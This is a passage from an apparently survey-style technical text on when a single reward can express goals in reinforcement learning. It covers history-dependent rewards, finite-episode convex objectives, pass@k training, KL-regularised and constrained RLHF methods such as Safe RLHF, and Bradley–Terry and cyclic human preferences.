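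*Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (2022), by David Abel and co-authors, studies how to convey a history-dependent reward to an agent built for Markov rewards. When the designer can write down the reward rule, a program can work out the necessary states. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) takes rules written in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and constructs the smallest equivalent MDP. When the agent does not know the rule, it has to use the rewards it receives to infer what to remember. Gaon and Brafman combine standard reinforcement learning with algorithms that learn automata, simple machines whose internal state summarises the past, and prove that some of the combinations converge to an optimal policy.

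Giving the whole reward at the end makes learning slow, because the agent gets no sign along the way of whether it is doing well. If partial histories also have utilities, the step-by-step reward of Bowling and colleagues gives the same total earlier.

### Judging a policy on a few episodes

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. An agent without memory has to choose between the rooms with equal probability each time it is in the middle. Over many episodes it covers both rooms equally, but in half of the episodes it explores one room twice and misses the other. An agent with memory goes to the room it has not seen, so it explores both in every episode.

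There is provably always a deterministic policy with memory that maximises the expected entropy of a single episode. A memoryless agent may have to randomise because it cannot tell which history led to its current state. When the best memoryless policies must randomise, they score strictly worse than the best policy with memory.

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, extend the analysis to other convex objectives and to any number of episodes, n. They pool the steps of all n episodes into one distribution and apply f to that. Suppose the designer trains for f(d) but judges the policy on n episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss compared with the best policy for n episodes is at most

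4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n),

where S is the number of states and L limits how steeply f can change. Halving this bound takes four times as many episodes.

The bound is very loose. With ten states, ten steps and δ = 0.05, it falls below the largest conceivable loss, 2L, only when n exceeds about 53,000. It also does not strictly apply to entropy, because entropy's slope is infinite at zero. In the two-step example, if an agent tosses a coin at each step, its entropy falls short of log 2 by an average of 0.35 when judged on one episode, 0.15 on two and 0.05 on five.

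*Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2023) compares the two kinds of policy in environments small enough to solve exactly, with 1,000 runs of each.

- **Exploration.** With three states and six steps, the policy with memory visited every state exactly twice in every run, for an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. The policy optimised for expected occupancy randomised in all three states and often visited them unevenly.
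- **Imitation.** The expert spent a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. Over 12 steps, the policy with memory matched this exactly every time, with four steps in one state and eight in the other. The other policy often missed.
- **Investment.** The agent chose between a safe asset paying 1 and a risky one paying 10 that could lead to a state paying nothing. The score was the average over the worst 40% of outcomes after five steps. The policy with memory, which could react to its gains and losses, did significantly better.

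These tests show that the mismatch is real, but not how large it is in realistic tasks. *Convex Reinforcement Learning in Finite Trials* also proves that finding the best policy for a single episode is NP-hard. For example, an agent might move between N connected points for N steps, with the goal of maximizing the entropy of its visits. The entropy can reach log N only if some route visits every point exactly once, so the task is closely related to the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

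Adding the history to the state makes the state space enormous, so the difficulty remains. With ten states, four actions and 20 steps, there are about 10³² possible histories. A tally of visits has only about 10 million possible final values, but that number grows quickly with the number of states. Mutti and colleagues suggest approximations such as recurrent networks, or policies that use only the last few steps. In a three-state version of the two-room problem, a memory of two steps is enough. In another small environment, where the agent swims against a current, any memory shorter than the episode reduces the entropy.

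Randomisation becomes useful again when several copies of an agent act at once without communicating. If identical robots explore a building with two wings and all follow the same deterministic policy, they all enter the same wing. Having each robot toss its own coin at the entrance spreads them out. If they can communicate, the group acts like one agent with memory, and a deterministic plan is again optimal.

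*The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon* (2024) considers the same question for runs that never end. A long run can average out chance events, but discounting puts most of the weight on early steps, so a single run may still differ considerably from the expectation.

### Limits per episode and limits on average

The same distinction separates a budget that applies every day from one that applies on average. Suppose half of a delivery robot's days are busy and half are quiet. The robot can make three deliveries per unit of battery on a busy day and one on a quiet day, and it can use zero, one or two units a day. If it may use at most one unit on any day, it makes two deliveries a day on average. If it may use at most one unit a day on average, it can use two on busy days and none on quiet days, and average three deliveries a day.

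If the state records how much battery the robot has used today, the daily limit becomes a ban on any action that exceeds it. The designer can penalise those actions, and a large enough finite penalty gives the right optimum. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a version by Sootla and colleagues in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the agent breaks the limit. The paper instead uses bounded changes in reward, which make it possible to prove how much the agent loses while learning.

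The record and the penalty serve different purposes. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) tested them separately. In a grid world, the agent needed both to perform well while staying within its limit. In a driving simulation, an agent with the record but no penalty learned to drive safely but was too cautious.

A record of today's battery use does not help with the average limit, because compliance also depends on the robot's other days. Adding the history gives another finite MDP with a larger polytope, and the average limit is still one linear constraint on it. By the earlier result, when the limit rules out every policy that would otherwise be best, only finitely many thresholds can have an equivalent reward. At a limit of one unit, a penalty between 1 and 3 per unit happens to work. At 0.8, the robot has to average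 1.6 units on busy days, which it can do only by randomising.

Mutti and colleagues list linearly constrained problems among those where the number of episodes makes no difference. That is correct for the constraint they write, which limits the expected occupancy, but not for limits that every episode has to meet.

### Multipliers as memory

A robot whose memory lasts from one day to the next can meet an average limit without randomising, for instance by using two units on four busy days out of five. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues generalise this idea by adding the Lagrange multipliers to the agent's state.

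During training, the method draws values of the multipliers λᵢ and holds them fixed while the agent learns to maximise

r₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ(rᵢ − cᵢ).

This produces one policy that takes the state s and the multipliers as inputs. After training, the policy's parameters stay fixed, but the multipliers start at zero and keep changing under the update rule from the previous section.

In the earlier example of an agent that monitors two regions from a base, λ₁ rises above 1 if the agent has neglected the first region, and the policy sends it there and keeps it there until it has caught up. Then λ₁ falls and the agent leaves. The multiplier records how far the agent has fallen behind.

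Each update raises λᵢ by at least η times the shortfall, where η is the step size. After K updates, the average shortfall is therefore at most λᵢ/(ηK), which goes to zero if λᵢ stays bounded, so the constraint holds in the limit. The multipliers stay bounded if some policy exceeds every threshold, because large multipliers then push the agent to exceed the thresholds, which lowers the multipliers again.

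Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run averages within a single run meet every threshold. The main reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest gap between a constraint's reward at any step and its threshold. A smaller η tightens this guarantee but makes the agent slower to correct a shortfall. In a simulation where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four different regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

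Primal–dual training also switches between policies, but it has to relearn the appropriate one each time. In the monitoring example, the policy's behaviour took about 8,000 more rollouts to change after λ₁ passed 1. The augmented policy already specifies how to act for each multiplier value.

The guarantee covers long runs, so an agent that restarts every 20 steps could miss its thresholds in many episodes. As with the changing rewards in the previous section, the agent does not plan for how its behaviour will affect the multipliers, so the method does not reduce the constraint to reward maximisation alone.

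### Risk-sensitive goals

Goals that concern risk depend on how much returns vary between episodes, which the occupancy measure d does not record. For example, if action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives 0, an agent that alternates between them for two steps always gets a return of 1. An agent that tosses a coin to choose one action and then repeats it gets a return of 0 or 2, but has the same occupancy measure as the first agent.

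Some of these goals use a concave utility u of the episode's return G, so that an extra unit matters less to an agent that already has a lot. The objective E[u(G)] is linear in the distribution over histories, so a single reward can express it exactly if the state includes memory. The state needs to record only the return so far and, with discounting, the time. For example, suppose u is the square root and the agent chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3. If its return so far is 0, it should take the sure 1, which has utility 1, compared with an average of 0.87 for the gamble. If it already has 4, it should gamble, because the average utility is 2.32, compared with 2.24 for the sure 1.

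A variance penalty is harder to express. The objective E[G] − c·Var[G] contains the square of an expected value, so it is not linear in the distribution over histories, and in general no reward ranks policies the same way. But the variance is the smallest value of E[(G − m)²] over all numbers m, so

E[G] − c·Var[G] = maxₘ E[G − c(G − m)²].

If the designer chooses the best m and gives a reward of G − c(G − m)² at the end of each episode, every policy that is optimal for this reward also maximises the original objective. The best m equals the mean return of the optimal policy, which isn't known in advance, so the designer has to search for it. Variance is also a questionable measure of risk. With c = 1, an agent prefers a certain return of 0 to an even chance of 0 or 10, although the gamble can never leave it worse off.

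The score in the investment test is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that this average equals the maximum over b of b − E[max(0, b − G)]/α. At the maximizing b, this is again the expected value of a concave utility.

| Goal | What a reward with memory can do |
|---|---|
| Expected utility of each episode's return | Rank all policies correctly |
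| A spending limit in every episode | Give the right optimum, with a large enough penalty |
| Mean return minus a variance penalty | Lead to an optimal policy, if the designer finds the right m |
| Average return over the worst episodes | Lead to an optimal policy, if the designer finds the right b |
| A limit on average spending or on the probability of an accident | Usually leave unintended policies tied with the right one |

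### Success within k attempts

Developers of language models often have an automatic checker for mathematics or code, so they can let a model try a problem several times and keep any answer that passes. The usual measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent answers is correct. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, then pass@k for that prompt is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

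The overall score is the average over prompts. Each p is linear in the model's policy, so pass@k is a concave utility. One can also describe pass@k as a reward for sets of answers, equal to 1 if any answer in the set is correct and 0 otherwise.

The attempts all follow the same policy, and none has access to the others, so they resemble robots that cannot communicate. Suppose a prompt is ambiguous and, given the information available to the model, the checker accepts answer A with probability 0.6 and answer B with probability 0.4.

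| Strategy | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 60% | 60% |
| Answer A with probability 0.6, otherwise B | 52% | 76% |
| Answer A, then B, remembering the first answer | 60% | 100% |

For two independent attempts, the mixed strategy is the only optimum, so no reward for single answers is equivalent to pass@2. If the model can instead learn to solve every prompt with certainty, doing so maximises both pass@1 and pass@k. The two objectives have different optima when the model is uncertain or has limited capacity.

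*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first using reinforcement learning to optimise pass@k directly. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) does this by adjusting the rewards of a whole batch together. For each prompt, the model writes n answers, and each correct answer receives k/n. The reward for an incorrect answer depends on the model's other answers to the prompt. It is k/n times the chance that k − 1 of them, drawn at random, include a correct one. With four answers and k = 2, a correct answer gets ½. An incorrect answer gets ⅙ if one of the other answers is correct, and ½ if all three are. In the second case, every pair contains a correct answer, so all four answers get the same reward and training favours none of them.

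Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models on the MATH benchmark. The table gives the share of problems each solved.

| Model | Training objective | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 22.2% | 37.1% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 51.2% | 55.4% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 48.6% | 59.0% | 61.9% |

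Training on the eight-attempt score raised the 16-attempt score by five or six points and lowered the single-attempt score by about two. Walder and Karkhanis also found that changing k, the number of attempts trained for, during training can improve both scores. Their method extends to graded rewards, where the score is the best of k results. In a toy problem whose reward rises up to a cliff edge and is zero beyond it, a larger k moves the best policy closer to the edge, because one good sample makes up for several that go over.

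For any one prompt, whatever raises p also raises pass@k. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, trace the loss on single attempts to the averaging over prompts. The gradient of pass@k multiplies each prompt's ordinary gradient by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, which gives more weight to prompts the model rarely solves. *RSPO* (2025) points out that a model that solves a prompt half the time fails ten attempts in a row less than once in 1,000, so improving on that prompt would barely raise pass@10.

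All prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that helps on one can hurt on another. Suppose an update lowers a model's success rate on an easy prompt from 90% to 88% and raises it on a hard one from 10% to 11%. Average pass@1 falls from 50% to 49.5%, but pass@10 rises from about 82.6% to 84.4% because ten attempts almost always solve the easy prompt. Barakat and colleagues prove that a small step along the pass@k gradient lowers pass@1 whenever prompts that conflict in this way carry enough of the weight. This trade helps a developer who can check ten answers, but hurts when users see only the first because of cost or the lack of a reliable checker.

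## Regularised and constrained training of language models

Most language model responses can't be checked automatically, so developers train a second model to score them. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fine-tune the language model on good example responses, which gives a reference policy, π_ref. People then compare pairs of responses, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model r(x, y), which gives response y to prompt x a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

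The reward model only approximates people's judgement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied this problem with a fixed "gold-standard" model in place of the human judges, and warn that raising the learned reward too far can lower the true score. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. They maximise

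E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the divergence for one prompt is Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), averaged over prompts, and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. With this term, the reward model no longer expresses the whole goal. But the same term makes it possible to enforce a budget with a fixed penalty, which fails in ordinary reinforcement learning because of ties.

### The KL term as part of the objective

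RLHF traditionally treats a complete response as a single action, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. The prompt is the state, and the occupancy measure is d(x, y) = D(x) π(y | x), where D(x) is the frequency of prompt x. Let d_ref be the occupancy measure of the reference policy. The model does not influence which prompts it receives, so D(x) cancels inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

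⟨r, d⟩ − β Σ d(x, y) log(d(x, y)/d_ref(x, y)).

The first term is linear in d, and the sum in the second is strictly convex. Training therefore minimises a strictly convex objective that combines ordinary reward maximisation with matching an expert, here the reference model. The objective is also convex if each token (a word or part of a word) counts as an action, because the probability of a complete response is linear in the token-level occupancies.

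As with entropy, the infinite slope at zero puts the optimum in the relative interior of K, so no fixed reward is equivalent to the objective.

Chittepu and colleagues, like many others, write the objective as the expected value of a "KL-regularized reward", r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). This expression contains the policy π, so it changes whenever the model does and is not a single fixed reward.

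### The optimal policy

The optimum has a simple formula. Fix a prompt and let

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives this derivation for β = 1.

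In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and Perez (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this view, the developer first chooses a target distribution, and reinforcement learning is one way to approximate it. They conclude that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for thinking about fine-tuning, partly because maximising the reward alone collapses the model's varied output into a degenerate distribution.

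Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards 1 and 0, the reference policy chooses each with probability ½, and β = 1. The first response then has weight e/2 and the second ½, so the optimal policy chooses them with probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, the same split as in the earlier example with an entropy bonus.

The gradient formula gives the fixed reward under which this policy is optimal without the KL term. Up to a constant, this reward is r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)). It equals 1 − log(0.731/0.5) = 0.62 for the first response and 0 − log(0.269/0.5) = 0.62 for the second. In general, every response to the prompt has the same reward, β log Z.

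The same reward model can lead to very different optimal policies, depending on β and the reference policy. With β = 10, the optimal policy gives the first response 52.5% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it gives that response almost always. If β is 1 but the reference policy gives the first response only 10% of the time, the optimal policy gives it 23% of the time, so the response with the lower reward is still more common.

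A small β also makes errors in the reward model more harmful. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the effect of such errors grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. Under the formula, for example, overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its odds against a correctly rated one by 1.6 when β = 1, and by 148 when β = 0.1.

### How regularisation restores a single reward

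Suppose the first response is detailed but sometimes harmful, and the developer wants the model to give it at most 60% of the time. Writing π₁ for its probability, the Lagrangian is

π₁ − KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ(π₁ − 0.6).

Apart from a constant, this is the KL-regularised objective with rewards 1 − λ and 0. At the optimum, the odds of the first response are e^(1−λ). A 60% share means odds of 1.5, so λ* = 1 − log 1.5, or about 0.595. At this penalty, (0.6, 0.4) is the only optimum. Without the KL term, λ* would be 1 and every policy would be optimal.

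The same argument works for any number of prompts, responses and constraints, provided that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin. Every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at λ*. The KL term makes the Lagrangian strictly concave in the policy, so it has only one maximiser, which must be the constrained solution. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to reduce constrained training to ordinary RLHF with a modified reward.

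In principle, any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref is the only optimum of the regularised objective when the reward is β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). A designer who wants the first response exactly 70% of the time can therefore use rewards of log 1.4 ≈ 0.34 and log 0.6 ≈ −0.51. As with the gradient formula, the designer must already know the policy to write down this reward.

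With the KL term, a single reward can again represent the constrained objective in the exact-optima sense, but it does not rank models the same way. At a penalty of 0.595, a model that gives the first response 65% of the time scores higher than one that gives it 50% of the time, although only the second respects the limit. The KL term does not support Sutton's version of the reward hypothesis either, because the agent is still not simply maximising an expected sum of rewards.

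The repair also depends on a reasonably large β. With β = 1, an error of 0.1 in the penalty moves the share of the first response by about 2.4 percentage points. With β = 0.01, the right penalty is 0.996, but a penalty of 0.99 gives a share of 73% and a penalty of 1 gives 50%. As β shrinks towards zero, the problem approaches the unregularised one, in which responses tie.

The KL term makes it harder to ban a response. Without it, any penalty above 1 on the first response would eliminate that response. With β = 1, a penalty of 10 still leaves the response with a probability of about 1 in 8,000, and no finite penalty reduces the probability to zero. A developer who wants a response never to appear has to remove it from the reference policy or filter the output.

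### What the right penalty depends on

The table shows how the right penalty changes in the two-response example when one part of the problem changes.

| Change | λ* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.595 |
| β is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.797 |
| The limit is 50% instead of 60% | 1 |
| The reference policy gives the first response 80% of the time | 1.981 |
| For half of the prompts, both responses have reward 0 | 0.07 |

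In the last row, the limit applies to the average over prompts. The model gives the first response 72% of the time on prompts where that response earns more and 48% of the time on the others. If users later send only prompts of the first kind, the model will give the first response 72% of the time and exceed the limit with no change in its parameters.

A penalty of 0.595 is therefore hard to interpret by itself. An auditor would need the reward model, β, the reference policy and the mix of prompts to work out which behaviour the penalty allows, but could check the 60% limit just by sampling responses and counting.

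Huang and colleagues compute λ* before training. In the regularised problem, the best Lagrangian value for each λ is

β E_x[log E_y[exp((r(x, y) + λh(x, y))/β)]],

where y comes from the reference policy and h is the constraint reward minus its threshold. This function is convex in λ, and the developer can estimate it from a stored sample of scored responses. Minimising it gives λ*, and the developer then trains the language model once, on r + λ*h.

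They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small language model that produces both harmless and harmful responses, with 1,000 prompts and 128 responses to each. For each of eight required levels of improvement in safety, they computed λ*, trained a model and measured its average safety score. The measured scores were close to the predicted ones. A larger λ made the model safer and less helpful. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the method overestimated λ*, particularly for strict requirements.

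More recent methods apply the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its parameters. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one such method, which adjusts how the model chooses its output. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) also relies on the single optimum at λ*, but notes that finding λ* by repeated optimisation takes too much computation during generation.

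### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning a year before Huang and colleagues did. Its starting point was that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. For example, if someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful.

In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or harmful after checking 14 categories of harm. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. This is evidence that two objectives can be easier to specify than one.

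The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model's scores are meant to be positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. They then trained the language model with an adjustable multiplier λ on the cost. They went through this process three times, and before the second and third rounds they searched for new prompts that produced harmful responses.

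Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, a lead of 364 points corresponds to winning about 89% of the time. The model improved on both goals, so they did not conflict overall at this stage, when Alpaca-7B still had room to improve on each.

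Dai and colleagues also trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier. This result does not show that a fixed weight cannot express the goal, because in theory, with a KL term, the constrained solution is the only optimum for some fixed weight. The seven weights may not have included the right one, or changing the weight during training may have made training easier.

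### Limits on a reward model's own score

*Safe RLHF* uses a constraint to limit harm. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) instead uses constraints to stop training from pushing a reward beyond the range where it is a good guide.

The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a human reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for human ratings, they averaged several other measures of quality and diversity. Increasing either reward first raised this score and then lowered it. They call the reward values where the score peaked proxy points. Because the two rewards were correlated, their best joint values differed from the proxy points for each reward alone.

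The most successful method reverses the usual roles of objective and constraint by keeping the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each reward to equal its proxy point. Each reward has its own multiplier, which can be negative because the constraint is an equality. This method scored higher than standard RLHF with fixed weights, even though the researchers chose those weights after ten trial runs. It also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results.

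Moskovitz and colleagues cite Szepesvári in warning that fixing the weights at their optimal values may not produce the right policy. Szepesvári's counterexample has no KL term, but the KL divergence is the main objective in the problem Moskovitz and colleagues study. An ideal optimiser with the right fixed weights would therefore find the right policy for their problem. The warning still applies to training a neural network, which may not reach that optimum.

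All these methods need some access to the true objective to find the proxy points. The researchers show that an automatic search can find good thresholds within one training run, but it still has to query the evaluation score. They tested two rewards on one dataset, and the range of workable thresholds was fairly narrow, so a search could succeed partly by luck.

### Rare severe failures

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because they found it hard to guarantee the safety of every response. Under a limit on the average, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Suppose 99 out of 100 responses from one model have a cost of −2 and the other has a cost of 100, which gives an average of −0.98. Every response from a second model has a cost of −0.5. A limit of −0.9 on the average would accept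 the first model and reject the second.

Two methods from the University of Massachusetts Amherst address different weaknesses of Safe RLHF. The first, by Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, addresses uncertainty about a model's average cost. Their algorithm sets aside some of the prompts and trains on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic cost limit. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost for the prompts it set aside. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. For example, with 1,000 test responses, a standard deviation of 10 and 95% confidence, the measured average must be at least 0.52 below the limit for the algorithm to return the model.

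With this procedure, the probability of accepting a model whose average cost is too high stays below a level the developer chooses. This guarantee is approximate because the test treats the sample average as normally distributed. The procedure still bounds only the average cost, so with enough test data it would accept the first model in the example above.

The second method, RAD, introduced by Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, uses the whole distribution of costs. It compares the trained model's costs with the reference model's at each quantile, for instance median with median. The developer chooses how much weight each quantile gets. Putting all the weight on the highest costs limits the average cost of the worst responses, which is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR).

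This constraint is not linear in the occupancy measure, so the algorithm gives each response a bonus that depends on the current quantiles of the model's costs. This is another case of a reward that changes during training.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, three times with each method. The table gives the share of responses that the cost model rated safe and the results of a comparison with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which response was less harmful, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

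| Training | Rated safe | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | More harmful than Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55% | 11.5% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |
| RAD, worst responses only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |

The gains over Safe RLHF are modest, and for the CVaR version the HarmBench difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. The CVaR version also lost some helpfulness, while helpfulness stayed about level with exponential weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst responses. A limit on average cost would therefore favour Safe RLHF, although the CVaR version better suits a developer who cares most about severe harm.

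RAD's constraint adds up the reductions in cost across all quantiles and ignores any increases. It therefore guarantees that tail risk falls only if these increases disappear, which Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues say typically happens near the end of training.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an approach by Chaudhary and colleagues that maximises the average regularised reward over the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) instead imposes a separate constraint on each training example, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. These per-example constraints are closer to what Dai and colleagues first wanted, although a model that meets them all in training may still fail on a new prompt.

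### Errors in the cost model

All these guarantees apply to the learned cost, not to actual harm. Across the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models ranked pairs of responses correctly about 75% of the time. They classified responses as safe or harmful with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the other two, when the prompts included more deliberate attacks. Training can exploit such errors by favouring harmful responses that the cost model rates as safe, just as it can exploit errors in a reward model.

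It therefore matters who judges the result. *Safe RLHF* used human labels to measure the drop from 53% to 2.45%. In the RAD experiment, the cost model that guided training also produced the "rated safe" figures, so the HarmBench comparison is better evidence than those figures.

Huang and colleagues prove that small errors in the reward and safety models cause proportionally small losses in the objective and small violations of the constraints. But they average these errors over responses from the reference policy. A trained model may often give responses that the reference policy rarely gives, and errors on those can be large without adding much to the average.

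A threshold on a learned cost is also harder to interpret than a limit such as 60%. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt reveal only differences in cost, so a cost model fits the data equally well if a constant is added to all its costs for that prompt. Dai and colleagues use the safety labels to place zero at the boundary between safe and harmful. Huang and colleagues instead require a minimum improvement over the reference model, which such constants do not affect. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues train their cost model on comparisons alone, so a cost of zero need not correspond to what people consider safe. An auditor can check that a model's average cost is below −10, but still has to work out what that means for users.

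### What a neural network can represent

The proof that λ* has a single optimum assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities. A language model's probabilities depend on shared parameters, so it may be unable to produce some combinations. In the two-response example, suppose that training could produce only two policies, one giving the first response 50% of the time and the other 73.1%. Under the 60% limit, the best permitted policy has an objective value of 0.50. The lowest upper bound from the Lagrangian is 0.55, at λ = 0.52, so there is a duality gap of 0.05. At that λ, the two policies tie, even with the KL term. A slightly larger penalty would make the permitted policy optimal here, but with many prompts and responses there may be no penalty that does so.

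Real language models are far more flexible than this, and the gap shrinks as flexibility grows. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, proves that the gap depends mainly on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises both main approaches to training. Methods that update the model and the multiplier together often fail to converge, while one-shot methods compute λ* for an ideal policy, which may not be the right multiplier for the actual network. The paper proposes alternating between updating the model and updating the multiplier, and proves that this finds an optimal constrained policy to within the gap caused by the network's limited flexibility.

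*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the convergence problem by applying optimistic updates, as in *ReLOAD*, to constrained RLHF. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty. The KL term makes a fixed penalty a reasonable choice for a budget, provided that the developer tests the finished model against the limit and repeats the test when the prompts change.

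## Human preferences that no single reward model fits

The training methods in the previous section rely on scores that developers fit to human comparisons. Constraints and KL terms limit the damage from errors in those scores. But for some preferences, no scores are accurate, however much data developers collect.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two responses to a prompt have scores r(y) and r(y′), a person prefers y with probability

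σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 1 point means a 73% chance. Developers choose the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. The model assumes that

- each response has one score, whatever it is up against;
- odds multiply, so if A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, A beats C by 6 to 1;
- all annotators share the same scores and differ only by chance;
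- the prompt and the responses contain everything else that affects the choice.

Even when all this holds, the scores don't determine how to rank mixtures of responses. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three responses scored 0, 0.69 and 2.20. A policy that gives the worst response two-thirds of the time and the best one a third of the time has an average score of 0.73, above the middle response's 0.69. Yet people would choose the middle response over this policy's output 50.5% of the time. If the policy is unrestricted, always giving the best response is optimal for both average score and human preference. The optimal policies for the two measures can differ once a constraint or a KL term keeps the policy from always giving that response.

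### Cycles and Nash learning

Suppose a third of annotators rank A above B above C, a third rank B above C above A, and a third rank C above A above B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each annotator's ranking is consistent, but no reward r can agree with all three majorities, because that would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a reward that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

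With three responses, they find that about 6% of the ways to divide annotators among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that if three or more annotators rank the responses at random, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

The theorem is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In its more general version, each response i has a weight λᵢ, and an annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining responses with probability proportional to weight. Across the whole population, response i then beats response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula with scores log λᵢ, so the population's preferences have no cycles. The theorem's cycles appear because a fixed number of annotators rank more and more responses.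 Real populations can still have cycles, as the three groups show, but the theorem is not evidence of how often they do.

Munos and colleagues avoid scores by training a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the policy with the best win rate against its strongest opponent:

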